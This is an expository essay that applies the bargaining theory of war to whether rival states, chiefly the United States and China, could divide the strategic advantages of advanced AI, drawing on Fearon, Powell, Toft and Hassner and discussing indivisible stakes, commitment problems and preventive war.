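# Whether the strategic advantages of advanced AI can be divided in a bargain between rivals

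## The bargaining model of war and the terms used for advanced AI

In international relations, the bargaining theory of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, and either could fight for it. Scholars who use the theory ask why the two did not agree to roughly the division that fighting would have produced, and so avoid the loss of lives and money. Researchers now apply the theory to the military and political advantages that a state might draw from very capable artificial intelligence, a stake that does not yet fully exist. This work is motivated by the prospect of a race, chiefly between the United States and China. The RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace that prospect to the expectation that the first state to develop such AI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". Governments that believe this could lose a good deal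 by racing and far more by fighting, but it is less obvious whether they have anything to divide instead.

### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys value, so both sides would have been better off reaching the same final settlement without it, even if the winner is glad to have fought. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) tried to explain why states fight despite this waste, and argued that several familiar accounts fail to do so. One is that states fight when they expect to gain more than they lose. That may explain why a state prefers war to getting nothing, but not why it prefers war to every deal its opponent could offer. Another is that no world government exists to stop states from using force, but being free to use force doesn't give them a reason to do so if fighting destroys value whatever the result.

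Fearon's model is short. States A and B dispute a stake worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole stake with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, both greater than zero and both in the same units as the stake. For a state that neither likes nor dislikes risk, the value of war is the average result minus the cost:

- A's value for war: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a = p − a
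- B's value for war: 1 − p − b

A peaceful split gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. A prefers the split to war when x is greater than p − a. B prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, or equivalently when x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A between p − a and p + b to war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width, a + b, equals the total the two sides would waste by fighting.

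If p = 0.6 and a = b = 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and the remaining 0.2 is lost to damage. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. For instance, a deal that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 leaves each with 0.1 more than war would.

This result does not depend on who holds what at the start. Suppose that A now has only 0.4 of the stake. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls a state dissatisfied when it would rather fight than live with the status quo. A is dissatisfied because war is worth 0.5 to it. B can hand over 0.1 and keep 0.5, whereas war would leave it with 0.3. B therefore gains 0.2 by conceding, which is the full cost of the war to both sides, and it would gain the same amount however large the necessary concession was. A state with complete information that faces a single, final bargain should always prefer to concede enough to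 avoid war.

The costs a and b are measured relative to the stake, so the same number of ruined cities counts for less when the stake is larger. If governments come to believe that advanced AI is worth nearly everything, a and b shrink, and the range shrinks with them. At a = b = 0.01, it runs only from 0.59 to 0.61. It never closes, but a narrow range leaves little room for error about p. Nuclear weapons widen the range by raising the costs of fighting. Fearon returned to the subject thirty years later in an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, where he argued that even a state without advanced AI could keep the ability to destroy some of an attacker's cities. If he is right, those costs stay very high and the range stays wide.

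The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that p has a true value, even if neither side knows it. The second is that neither state enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the third is that the stake can be divided at any point between 0 and 1. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) list further simplifications, namely that there are only two players, that each acts as a single mind, and that war settles the matter for good. Other researchers have relaxed all of these. Fearon set aside the case of leaders who collect the benefits of war while their citizens bear the losses, though he thought it very important in practice.

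The same arithmetic applies to a race if p is the chance that A gets to the decisive technology first, and a and b are what each side loses by racing, including through accidents caused by haste. Brundage, in his essay in the 2025 collection, argues that companies and countries will cut corners on safety because being first brings rewards. But a race, unlike a war, also builds something useful, so not all of the money spent on it is wasted. The case for bargaining instead of racing therefore rests more on the dangers than on the spending.

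### Why bargains fail

If a range always exists, something must keep states from finding a point in it or from staying there. Fearon named three candidates.

- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength and its willingness to fight that the other does not, and each has a reason to misrepresent them in order to get a better deal.
- **Commitment problems.** A bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it, typically because it has grown stronger in the meantime.
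- **Issue indivisibility.** No available division of the stake falls inside the bargaining range. If the whole stake must go to one side, the only possible shares for A are 0 and 1, and neither lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

Fearon found indivisibility the least convincing of the three explanations for war, since states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, and Powell argues that it is really a commitment problem. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so they can't be used to forecast it. Many states that have secrets and no way to bind themselves to a deal stay at peace.

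Private information can prevent a deal by making the rivals disagree about p, A's chance of victory. Suppose that A estimates p at 0.6 and B estimates it at 0.3. With costs of 0.1 each, A will accept no less than 0.5 and B will offer no more than 0.4. They reach no deal, even though the true p leaves a range of deals that both would prefer to war. In general, the two sides see no acceptable deal once A's estimate exceeds B's by more than a + b. A difference of opinion alone does not explain war, because the two could share what they know. The disagreement can persist because B has no reason to believe what A tells it.

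Rivals find it harder to judge each other's strength in AI than in tanks or missiles. A rival can count missiles, whereas progress in AI lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, as Kreps points out in her essay in the 2025 collection. The most capable model may also be one that a company uses only internally, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates such systems as harder to monitor than publicly released ones. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) notes that governments also have strategic reasons to hide the models they use in diplomacy and intelligence, and the tests they apply to them.

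Some of the uncertainty is shared by both sides. In a rivalry between states, a government may not know what its own AI system can do. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems, and lists the difficulty of measuring what such systems can do among the reasons bargaining might fail. On a strict reading of Fearon, shared ignorance should not cause war, because rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of p. But real analysts may well reach different estimates when a technology is new and has no record of use in war.

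The prospects for peace also depend on what a state hides. If A and B both know p but not the other's costs of fighting, a mediator can propose that A take p. In the example, p is 0.6, which lies inside the range for any positive costs, so both accept. If the balance of power itself is private, Baliga and Sjöström report that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even where the parties can sign a binding treaty. A strong state will settle only for a large share, and a weak state will pose as strong to get one unless large claims carry some risk of war. Secrets about AI capability mostly create this worse problem, since they bear on who would win.

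Better information should help prevent war, and there is a little evidence that it does. *AI prediction services and risks of war* reports that states with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to be in disputes with many deaths, though these states also differ from others in many other ways. The essay argues that better prediction by AI would probably not have the same effect, because states would work harder to stay unpredictable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly argues that such bargaining failures come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not prevent them.

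Inspection also exposes other secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that states could limit this exposure by keeping the computers that train the most advanced systems separate from those that run military ones. Kreps goes further and argues that fast development that is reasonably visible to rivals would be safer than a long period of uncertainty. But her argument assumes this visibility, and she grants that a state betting on a temporary advantage may refuse it.

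### The terms for advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, though definitions vary in the details. The editors of the 2025 collection let each contributor choose a definition and found that most included at least human-level performance, a general rather than narrow scope, and some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Fearon considers that phrase "more of a placeholder than a definition" and prefers to ask what such a system could not do. For example, it could not know which way a general will attack if he decides by a private coin toss.

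Compute means the chips and processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI systems. Brundage expects that states trailing the leader will not be far behind, and that compute will be their main constraint.

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is the ability of one actor to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* credits the exact term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A DSA is relative, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might achieve very little now. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a similar definition and think it "not at all clear" that AI could provide such an advantage, but add that fear of one could still drive a rival to attack.

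If A had a DSA, it would almost surely win a war at almost no cost, so p would be close to 1 and a close to 0. With p = 0.99 and a = 0.01, A will accept nothing below 0.98, which leaves B at most 0.02. A bargaining range still exists, because B would rather take 0.02 than fight and lose, but B's government would not consider that a settlement. B therefore has an interest in making a deal earlier that will still hold after p has changed.

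### What there is to divide

A proposal to "share AI" could refer to several different things. The easiest to picture is the income from AI systems, such as profits and tax revenue. Because this is money, the parties can split it in any proportion and adjust the split every year.

Rival states might instead divide the inputs to AI, especially compute. Chips come in countable units, but two states with the same number of chips may get different results from them.

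Control rights are rights to decide how an AI system is built and used. They are distinct from rights to its proceeds, much as a company can issue shares that pay a dividend but carry no vote. A state could receive half the income from a foreign AI project and have no say in whether the project designs weapons.

Security here means a state's safety from what a rival could do to it with AI. In the extreme case, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", a state uses its decisive strategic advantage (DSA) to undermine another country's survival. Governments probably care about security most. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the claim that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", and a payment does not remove such a disadvantage.

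Security does not divide into shares that add up to 1. Two states may both be safe from invasion if each can destroy the other, and an arms race may leave both less safe than before. Security also does not depend simply on wealth. North Korea's economy is tiny beside those of the United States, China or South Korea, yet Fearon judges that its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by any of them. A rich state without such a deterrent could be much more vulnerable.

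Two rivals who each expect that one of them may gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) need a division of income, inputs or control that leaves both secure enough to prefer it to racing or fighting. The division must also give whichever rival becomes stronger a reason to keep honouring it. Negotiators can split the income from AI to the dollar, but this does not show that they can divide the safety each rival wants from the other.

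## What it means for a stake to be indivisible

In the bargaining model, a stake is indivisible if no available division falls inside the bargaining range. This differs from the ordinary meaning, that a thing can't be cut up without ruining it. In the earlier example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning and the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If the stake must go whole to one side, A's share is either 0 or 1, and both are outside the range. A would rather fight for an expected 0.5 than accept 0, and B would rather fight for an expected 0.3 than let A have everything.

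By this definition, whether a stake is indivisible depends on the cost of war as well as on the stake itself. If the stake comes in three equal blocks, A can take two of them, or about 0.67, and both sides do better than by fighting. If it comes in four, A's possible shares are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and none of these lies strictly between 0.5 and 0.7. Lower costs narrow the range of shares that both sides prefer to war, so the blocks have to be smaller. Higher costs widen it, and if fighting cost B more than 0.4, B would expect to end up with less than nothing and would hand over the whole stake instead. This is why Fearon wrote that rational war over an indivisible issue takes "small costs for fighting and bad luck". Two nuclear powers might settle even an all-or-nothing dispute peacefully, although one would get nothing.

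### Lumps, thresholds and relative goods

People use the word "indivisible" for three conditions that have different remedies. The simplest is physical lumpiness. Only one person at a time can sit on a throne, so if two claimants want only the title, one gets everything and the other gets nothing. But a throne usually comes with revenues, offices and some say over the succession, which claimants can divide, so it is indivisible only to the extent that they want the title itself.

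A strategic hill poses a different problem because its military value jumps at a threshold. If whoever holds the summit can shell the valley below, A could own 90% of the slope and have almost none of the military value, because B's 10% includes the summit. The rivals can divide the land to the metre but not its military value, and only the value enters the model. They might still agree that neither will put guns on the summit, which would remove the jump instead of giving one side the advantage.

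A military lead is a relative good, which means one side can gain more of it only if the other has less. This alone doesn't make it indivisible. Two states dividing a valley also gain only at each other's expense, yet they can draw the border anywhere. Unlike land, a lead can't increase for both sides at once. If each builds ten more missiles, the gap between them stays the same. They can still adjust the gap, even to zero, and if its value rises gradually with its size, some gap will fall within the bargaining range. A lead becomes indivisible when it also has a threshold, for instance if being a year ahead lets a state disarm its rival. A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) would be a threshold of that kind.

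Holy sites are harder to classify because a wall can physically divide a shrine, but the two sides may not value the parts. Breger (2021), writing about Jerusalem, describes the attitude of many on both sides: "If you don't control a place absolutely, you have nothing." Some believers feel that a site loses its sacredness if the other side sets foot on it. In the model, this puts the threshold at 100%, so an even split is worth 0 to each side instead of 0.5. In *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, the political scientist Monica Duffy Toft (2001) compares this kind of stake to the child in the judgment of Solomon, which could be cut in two, but would then be worth nothing to either woman.

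### Why Fearon expected few such wars

Fearon thought that most disputes between states are too complicated to have only two possible outcomes, and that when a dispute does have only two, money can make a compromise possible. Suppose A takes the whole stake and pays B an amount t. A ends up with 1 − t and B with t. A prefers this to war if t is less than 0.5, and B prefers it if t is more than 0.3. Both sides therefore prefer any payment between 0.3 and 0.5 to war, even though the stake itself can't be split.

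States have transferred territory by agreement before. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Baliga and Sjöström add that in 238 BC Carthage avoided a war with Rome by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. Fearon mentions that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid fighting over it, but the two countries went to war that year.

Linking the dispute to another one works the same way, except that the compensation is a concession in the other dispute instead of money. The rivals could also take turns. If A holds the stake for three years in every five, its average share is 0.6. Or they could draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts without an internal war.

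Fearon admitted that states often cannot use these devices. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and he doubted that anyone had thought of letting the candidates alternate. Alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that no government could have justified it at home. Nationalism has also made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it was in the seventeenth century. He concluded that the obstacle in such cases is usually something like domestic politics rather than the nature of the stake.

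Toft finds the appeal to side payments troubling because it only replaces the question of why people see a stake as indivisible with the question of why some of them take the money and others don't. She lists the Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens among those who refused. Their refusals don't prove that no payment would have worked, since an offer can be too small or come from a government that nobody trusts to pay. But they do suggest that people can reject every deal actually offered over a stake that is divisible in principle.

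### Powell's lottery

Powell went further than Fearon and argued that even a truly indivisible stake leaves a bargaining range. Suppose A and B agree to draw lots for it, with a 0.6 chance for A. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. War gives them the same odds but destroys part of the prize, so it is worth only 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Each side therefore gains 0.1 by drawing lots instead of fighting.

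The argument holds however complicated the conflict is, because any conflict gives each side some probability of ending up with the stake and destroys some value along the way. A lottery with the same probabilities that destroys nothing is better for both sides. Powell notes that this is true even for states that enjoy taking risks, because the lottery offers them the same gamble as war.

Whichever side loses the draw would rather fight than accept the result, because the loser holds 0, while war would still be worth 0.5 to A or 0.3 to B. Each side can foresee this, so neither has much reason to agree to the draw. Powell compares the problem to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves legal fees only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. He therefore counts two rationalist explanations for war, not three. Fearon had also written of "essentially just two mechanisms", but he set indivisibility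 aside because he thought it rare in practice.

If a lottery is unenforced, the loser will accept the result only if war would leave it with less than nothing, which requires war to cost A more than 0.6 and B more than 0.4. At those costs, either side would have conceded the stake without a draw. The lottery therefore helps only if something else changes the loser's choice, such as a bond worth more than 0.5 that A forfeits by fighting, or a third party strong enough to hand over the prize. Possession might also deter the loser if holding the summit made the winner almost unbeatable, but the loser could still attack between the draw and the handover.

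### Whether the reduction is complete

Indivisibility can help cause war even though, as Powell shows, a better deal than war is always conceivable. If A and B can split a stake 0.6 to 0.4, neither needs to trust the other's promise, because after the split each still holds more than war would bring it. Baliga and Sjöström call this kind of compromise self-enforcing. The two states are just as unable to bind themselves as they were with the lottery, yet they stay at peace. Their inability leads to war when there is no middle option. It seems fair to say that both conditions cause the war and that removing either would prevent it. Rivals could look for a finer division or a payment to create a middle option, or for a guarantor to enforce their promises.

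It is also an unusual commitment problem. Most of those Powell analyses arise from large, rapid shifts in power, whereas here A's chance of winning a war stays at 0.6 throughout. The side that breaks the deal does so because it lost the draw.

The reduction fails outright where people object to the lottery itself. Baliga and Sjöström point out that pride and ideology can rule out settling a dispute by coin toss. In the example, the draw saves each side only 0.1. If A's leaders would lose more than 0.1 in self-respect or in support at home by voluntarily gambling the stake away, they would prefer war even with a perfect guarantor. War is a gamble too, but a government that loses a war can at least claim that it defended the stake, which it could not claim after losing a coin toss. For leaders who object this strongly, indivisibility is a separate cause of war that better enforcement would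 not remove.

Powell's proof also assumes that both sides agree on p. Rivals who disagree about who would win a war will disagree about the odds of the draw. Perhaps for reasons like these, some teachers of the subject have not adopted his revision. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) still list indivisible goods as a cause of war, alongside uncertainty and shifting power.

### Homelands

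Toft argues that ethnic war becomes likely when a minority demands independence for the territory it lives on and the state regards that territory as indivisible. She expects the demand to come mostly from groups that form a majority in one region, especially if they consider it their homeland. She expects states to refuse when they contain several such groups, because one secession might encourage the next.

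To test this, she used Minorities at Risk, a dataset of 275 politically active groups, and scored each group by its most serious rebellion between 1985 and 1998, from 0 for none to 7 for protracted civil war. Among the 207 groups with usable data on where they lived, those that were a majority in their region averaged 2.78. Groups that lived together in one region but were a minority there averaged 1.17, dispersed groups 0.66 and urban groups 0.33. In a second regression, living in a perceived homeland was associated with a score 0.88 points higher, other things equal.

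The results for states were much weaker. Living in a country with three or more regionally concentrated groups made no statistically significant difference, but Toft explains that 91% of the groups in the dataset lived in such countries, which left few others to compare them with. Groups in resource-rich regions rebelled slightly less than others, which she takes as an indirect sign that states fight over precedent rather than wealth. That result only just reaches the loosest conventional level of significance.

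These figures support a link between where a group lives and whether it rebels, though settlement patterns explain only about 17% of the variation. They don't measure whether anyone thought the territory was indivisible. According to Toft, a regional majority can also raise and organise fighters more easily than most other groups, so it may rebel because it has a better chance of winning.

Her comparison of two Russian republics comes closer to people's motives. Tatars made up 48.5% of Tatarstan's population, and 68% of Tatars lived outside it. Their leaders bargained with Moscow over taxes and oil and signed a treaty in February 1994. In Chechnya, Chechens were a clear majority, with about 715,000 of just over a million people. Their leader, Dzhokhar Dudayev, declared independence in November 1991, and Russia sent in troops in December 1994.

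Moscow had little material reason to keep Chechnya, which produced less than 1% of Russia's industrial output and cost more than it brought in. President Yeltsin later wrote that letting it go "would be the beginning of the collapse of the country". This is good evidence for Toft's argument about precedent, but it isn't obviously evidence of indivisibility, because Yeltsin was worried about what other republics would demand next. If he could have convinced them that Chechnya was an exception, he could have let it go. Toft later recommended independence for Chechnya, partly because Russia no longer faced any other viable secession movement.

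The Chechen side fits the idea better. Dudayev rejected proposals that put economic stability ahead of political freedom, and treated statehood as the only guarantee of survival. But Soviet leaders had deported most Chechens in 1944, and more than a quarter of the deportees died. People with that history might refuse autonomy because they see their homeland as indivisible, or because they don't trust Moscow to respect the terms, which is an ordinary commitment problem, and the Chechen case doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

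Toft also compared how 59 civil conflicts ended between 1989 and 1996. Those over territory were three times as likely to end in a ceasefire or stalemate as in a victory or peace agreement. Those over who governs were half as likely to end in stalemate as to be resolved. So the throne, the textbook example of an indivisible stake, may in practice be easier to settle than land, because rivals can share out government posts. However, the comparison counts military victories as resolutions, so it is weaker evidence about bargaining than it first appears.

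### Holy places

The political scientist Ron Hassner (2003), in *To Halve and to Hold*, argues that how believers experience the sacred makes sacred sites indivisible in a way that other land is not. His evidence comes from case studies. In *War on Sacred Grounds* (2025 edition), he examines the failure to reach a settlement at the Temple Mount, or Haram el-Sharif, which led to the clashes of 2000, and the dispute at Ayodhya in India, where competing Hindu and Muslim claims ended in the destruction of a mosque in 1992.

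Hassner contrasts these failures with two compromises that worked better, in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979, during a hostage crisis at Islam's holiest site. He treats both as examples of managing a dispute, not of dividing a site, and concludes from Mecca that governments should work with the religious authorities who interpret the rules of a holy place. Elsewhere he writes that coexistence "is only possible where it matters the least", at small folk shrines. Because he chose sites that people were already fighting over, his cases can show how indivisibility obstructs a settlement but not how often it does.

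Two other scholars doubt that religion makes these disputes as rigid as Hassner believes. Cesari (2021), in *Time, Power, and Religion*, compares the Temple Mount with Ayodhya and argues that the sacredness of the nation has displaced the religious meaning of both sites. If she is right, the obstacle is closer to the domestic politics that Fearon had in mind. The anthropologist Richard Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, accepts that shrines and sacred objects generally cannot be divided but argues that sacred land can. He says believers hold an abstract idea of the land that must stay whole, and that this idea may bear little resemblance to the territory on a map. From 1972, Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel transferred governance of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and dismantled the Israeli settlements there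 in 2005.

Toft has replied to this argument, in a passage that Sosis quotes, that a belief people have constructed may be as hard to change as a physical fact. In Gaza, either such a belief gave way or the governments never fully held it. It is hard to tell which, because leaders who would accept a division have good reason to deny it while they are still bargaining. Stacie Goddard argues that the way leaders justify their claims during bargaining can make territory indivisible.

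## Why shifting power can defeat a bargain over a divisible stake

Two rivals may fight even if they can split a stake as finely as they like, both know the odds of a war, and neither objects to a deal on principle. This can happen when one of them is about to become much stronger. The other can't rely on today's terms lasting, so it may do better by fighting while its chances are still good. A war that a state starts for this reason is a preventive war.

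Better information doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure for years how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. Britain went to war after they had become fairly confident that he wanted more than they would give.

### Powell's condition

To model a power shift, Powell replaces the one-off stake with an income of 1 that arrives every year. States value later income less. With a discount factor of 0.9, next year's income is worth 0.9 today, the following year's is worth 0.81, and so on. The whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

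Let A be the rising state and B the declining one. Either can fight for the whole stream, which is worth 10, and war reduces each side's payoff by 1. At even odds, war today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each side, so peace saves a total of 2.

B will keep the peace only if A leaves it at least 4. A can hand over all of this year's income, which is worth 1, but it can credibly promise only part of the income from later years. A will be free to fight next year, so it will not settle for less than war would bring it then. Of that later income, B can count only on the remainder, discounted by a year.

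Suppose A and B dispute a stake that yields 1 a year and is worth 10 in total, because both discount each year's yield by a factor of 0.9. The winner of a war takes the whole stake, and each side loses 1 by fighting. A's chance of winning is 0.5 now, so B can get 5 − 1 = 4 by attacking. If A's chance will rise to 0.95 next year, war will then be worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 to A, which leaves at most 1.5 for B. Even if A gives B all of this year's yield, the most it can credibly offer today is 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, so B attacks. If A's chance will rise only to 0.6, war next year will be worth 5 to A, which can therefore offer up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 today, enough to keep the peace. B does better by attacking only if A's chance will rise above about 0.77.

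For the general case, let V be the value of the stream, δ the discount factor, and W the value of war to a state. B fights when:

- W_B(now) > 1 + δ[V − W_A(next year)]

The stream is worth this year's income plus the discounted value of the rest, so 1 + δV equals V. Making that substitution and subtracting W_A(now) from both sides gives Powell's condition for war:

- δW_A(next year) − W_A(now) > V − [W_A(now) + W_B(now)]

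The left side measures how much A's power grows in a year, and the right side is the surplus that peace preserves. In the example, the surplus is 2. The left side is 3.65 if A's chance rises to 0.95 and 0.5 if it rises to 0.6.

The stake is perfectly divisible, and in every year some division would leave both sides better off than war. A deal that split every year's income equally would be worth 5 to each side, compared with 4 from war. B refuses it because next year A could get 8.5 by fighting and would no longer accept 5.

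The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.95 in nine yearly steps of 0.05, A could offer B up to 5.95 at the start and could keep it satisfied in every later year. If the rise took three steps of 0.15, A could hand over the entire income for three years and its offer would still be worth only about 3.8, just short of the 4 B could get by fighting. Higher costs of war also make a bargain easier to reach. If war cost each side 2 instead of 1, B would get only 3 by fighting and A could offer 3.25, enough to keep the peace even with the sudden jump to 0.95.

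A's offer is low partly because it can't pay out future income today. If it could raise another 1.65 now, by borrowing or handing over assets, B would have its 4 and A would keep 6. Baliga and Sjöström (2013) argue in *Bargaining and War* that being unable to make binding promises leads fully informed states to war only if something limits what they can transfer.

The same mechanism explains why a first-strike advantage is dangerous. A state that decides to negotiate gives its rival the chance to attack first, which Powell treats as another sudden shift in power, one that can happen without either side growing.

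### Stakes that confer power

In the example, A grows stronger whatever the two states agree to. With AI, the agreement itself might cause the shift in power, because a state that receives advanced chips or models gets the income they produce and possibly a better chance of winning a war.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, analysed this problem for territory. Two states, A and B, divide land every year, and each state's share determines its odds in a war the next year. Fearon found that the states never fight, provided that they don't enjoy gambling, the land can be divided at any point, and small transfers change the odds only slightly. Each concession leaves B weaker against A's next demand, but A keeps each demand small enough that B would rather concede than fight.

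Suppose the numbers are the same as before and each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. When the land is split evenly, war is worth 4 to B. If A demands 1% of the land and B concedes it, B gets 0.49 this year, and war next year will be worth 3.9 to B. Conceding is therefore worth 0.49 + 0.9 × 3.9 = 4, the same as fighting. B concedes, and the same calculation applies the following year. After fifty years A has all the land without a fight. This is often called salami tactics.

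The slicing can also stop. If the odds respond only half as strongly to land, A's demands shrink each year and the division approaches 70 to 30, a case Fearon calls defence dominance. If the odds respond more than one for one, which he calls offence dominance, the state that starts out larger usually ends up with everything or nearly everything.

Concessions fail when one of them sharply increases the other side's power. Suppose A holds 30% of the land but has even odds in a war. War is worth 4 to A and its present share is worth only 3, so A will fight unless B gives it more land. However, the next strip of land, no matter how thin, includes a mountain pass that would raise A's chance of winning to 0.8. War would then be worth 7 to A, so B could keep at most 3 in any later bargain. Conceding the strip would give B at most 0.7 now plus 0.9 × 3 later, or 3.4 in total. B expects 4 from fighting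 now, so it fights.

In Fearon's version, a jump of any size in a state's chance of winning can cause war if the states are patient enough, so even a river or ridge that gives a slight military advantage could cause one. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the losses from war as a one-time amount, which becomes trivial relative to future income if the states are patient enough. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of all later income, only a large jump can cause it. When that fraction is a fifth, A's chance of winning has to jump by at least 0.25.

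Coarse divisions can have a similar effect. Fearon finds that if land changes hands only in fixed blocks, a patient state may fight rather than give up one. Baliga and Sjöström classify the jump in power as a form of issue indivisibility, because it can rule out every transfer that both sides prefer to war. Powell's term, "commitment problem", seems more useful, because a binding promise by A not to exploit the pass would restore peace.

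A transfer can also make the recipient more cautious. Baliga and Sjöström note that a state that has already received a great deal has more to lose in a war and less left to win. Whether this caution outweighs the recipient's greater strength depends on the case.

Rivals could share AI in instalments if each instalment added only a little military power. If AI becomes decisive at some threshold, they might agree on every instalment except the one that crosses it. Even if every instalment is small, the weaker side could lose its independence through a series of concessions that are each reasonable.

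### Promises made before a decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) would be the extreme case of a jump in power. The argument that no earlier promise could survive it runs as follows:

1. A state that develops superintelligence alone may gain a DSA, for instance by outgrowing the rest of the world, inventing new weapons, or becoming able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them.
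2. States keep inconvenient agreements largely because other states can punish them for cheating, mainly by withdrawing trade and military cooperation.
3. Nobody can effectively punish a state with a DSA, whether it breaks a new promise or one it made before it had the advantage.
4. Rivals can foresee this, so a promise made today is worth no more to them than the future winner's goodwill.
5. A rival that doubts this goodwill may prefer to fight before the advantage arrives.

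On this argument, rivals would much rather let the other side have superintelligence than risk a nuclear war, if the winner could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other countries alone.

In the running example, a DSA would make war next year worth the full 10 to A, since A would win for certain at no cost. The most A could credibly offer B is this year's income of 1, so B would attack today if war cost B less than 4.

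By definition, nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), so the argument depends on its other steps. Analysts disagree about whether AI could provide a DSA at all. The argument also gives little reason to expect that a state able to break its promise would do so. A state that has almost everything could give up some of it with little loss, and its own voters, courts or soldiers might insist that it keep its word.

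Suppose A promises B half of the income for good, but B would get only this year's half if A cheated. Peace is then worth 5 to B if A is honest and 0.5 if it isn't, so B must be about 78% confident in A's honesty to prefer peace to a war worth 4. If war cost B 3 instead of 1, B would need to be only about 33% confident. Rivals who trust each other very little might therefore still keep the peace if war would cost them enough.

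A could also bargain over its own rise. If it stopped a project or gave up part of its capability now, next year's odds would change, and B would not have to rely on A's promises about how it will behave once it is dominant. B would still have to be able to verify the concession, and A would have to be unable to reverse it quickly.

### How likely preventive war is

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a state's bid for AI dominance to provoke its rivals into action. Their central idea is "mutually assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* as an analogue of nuclear deterrence in which rivals would answer any aggressive bid with preventive sabotage. By contrast, Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war much less likely in their RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive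 Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the case for MAIM into three claims. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that China will therefore use sabotage to prevent this, and the third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. If all three are right, the result is deterrence. Major war is most likely if China acts and the United States doesn't back down. So one can agree with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that rivals would resort to sabotage and still think a full-scale war unlikely.

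In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons for doubting that states would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. States could also strike data centres, but the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. Citing Burdette and Demelash, among others, Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine either country going to war over ostensibly harmless activity by the other.

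These objections fit the bargaining model well. B's preventive war is worth 4 in the example only because victory settles the dispute permanently. If an attack only delayed A by a year or two, B would fight a war and then still face the same shift in power. B could also easily lose more in a nuclear exchange than the whole stake is worth.

Rendall and colleagues don't consider these reasons decisive. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. They add that an AI race could raise the risk of war in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Their point about science fiction looks weaker than the others, since they quote President Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

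The risk of preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, discusses RAND's work on preventive attack and concludes that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He warns that advisers who explain to governments how much AI could change the world may also give them a reason to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also deter leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

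Some historical evidence supports each side. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers have sometimes launched preventive wars when they feared subjugation. But the United States considered attacking the Soviet Union before the Soviets acquired a large nuclear force, and did not do so. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Eisenhower apparently believed that deterrence would work, but worried about paying for it forever. An endless AI race could put leaders in a similar position even if neither side pulled ahead.

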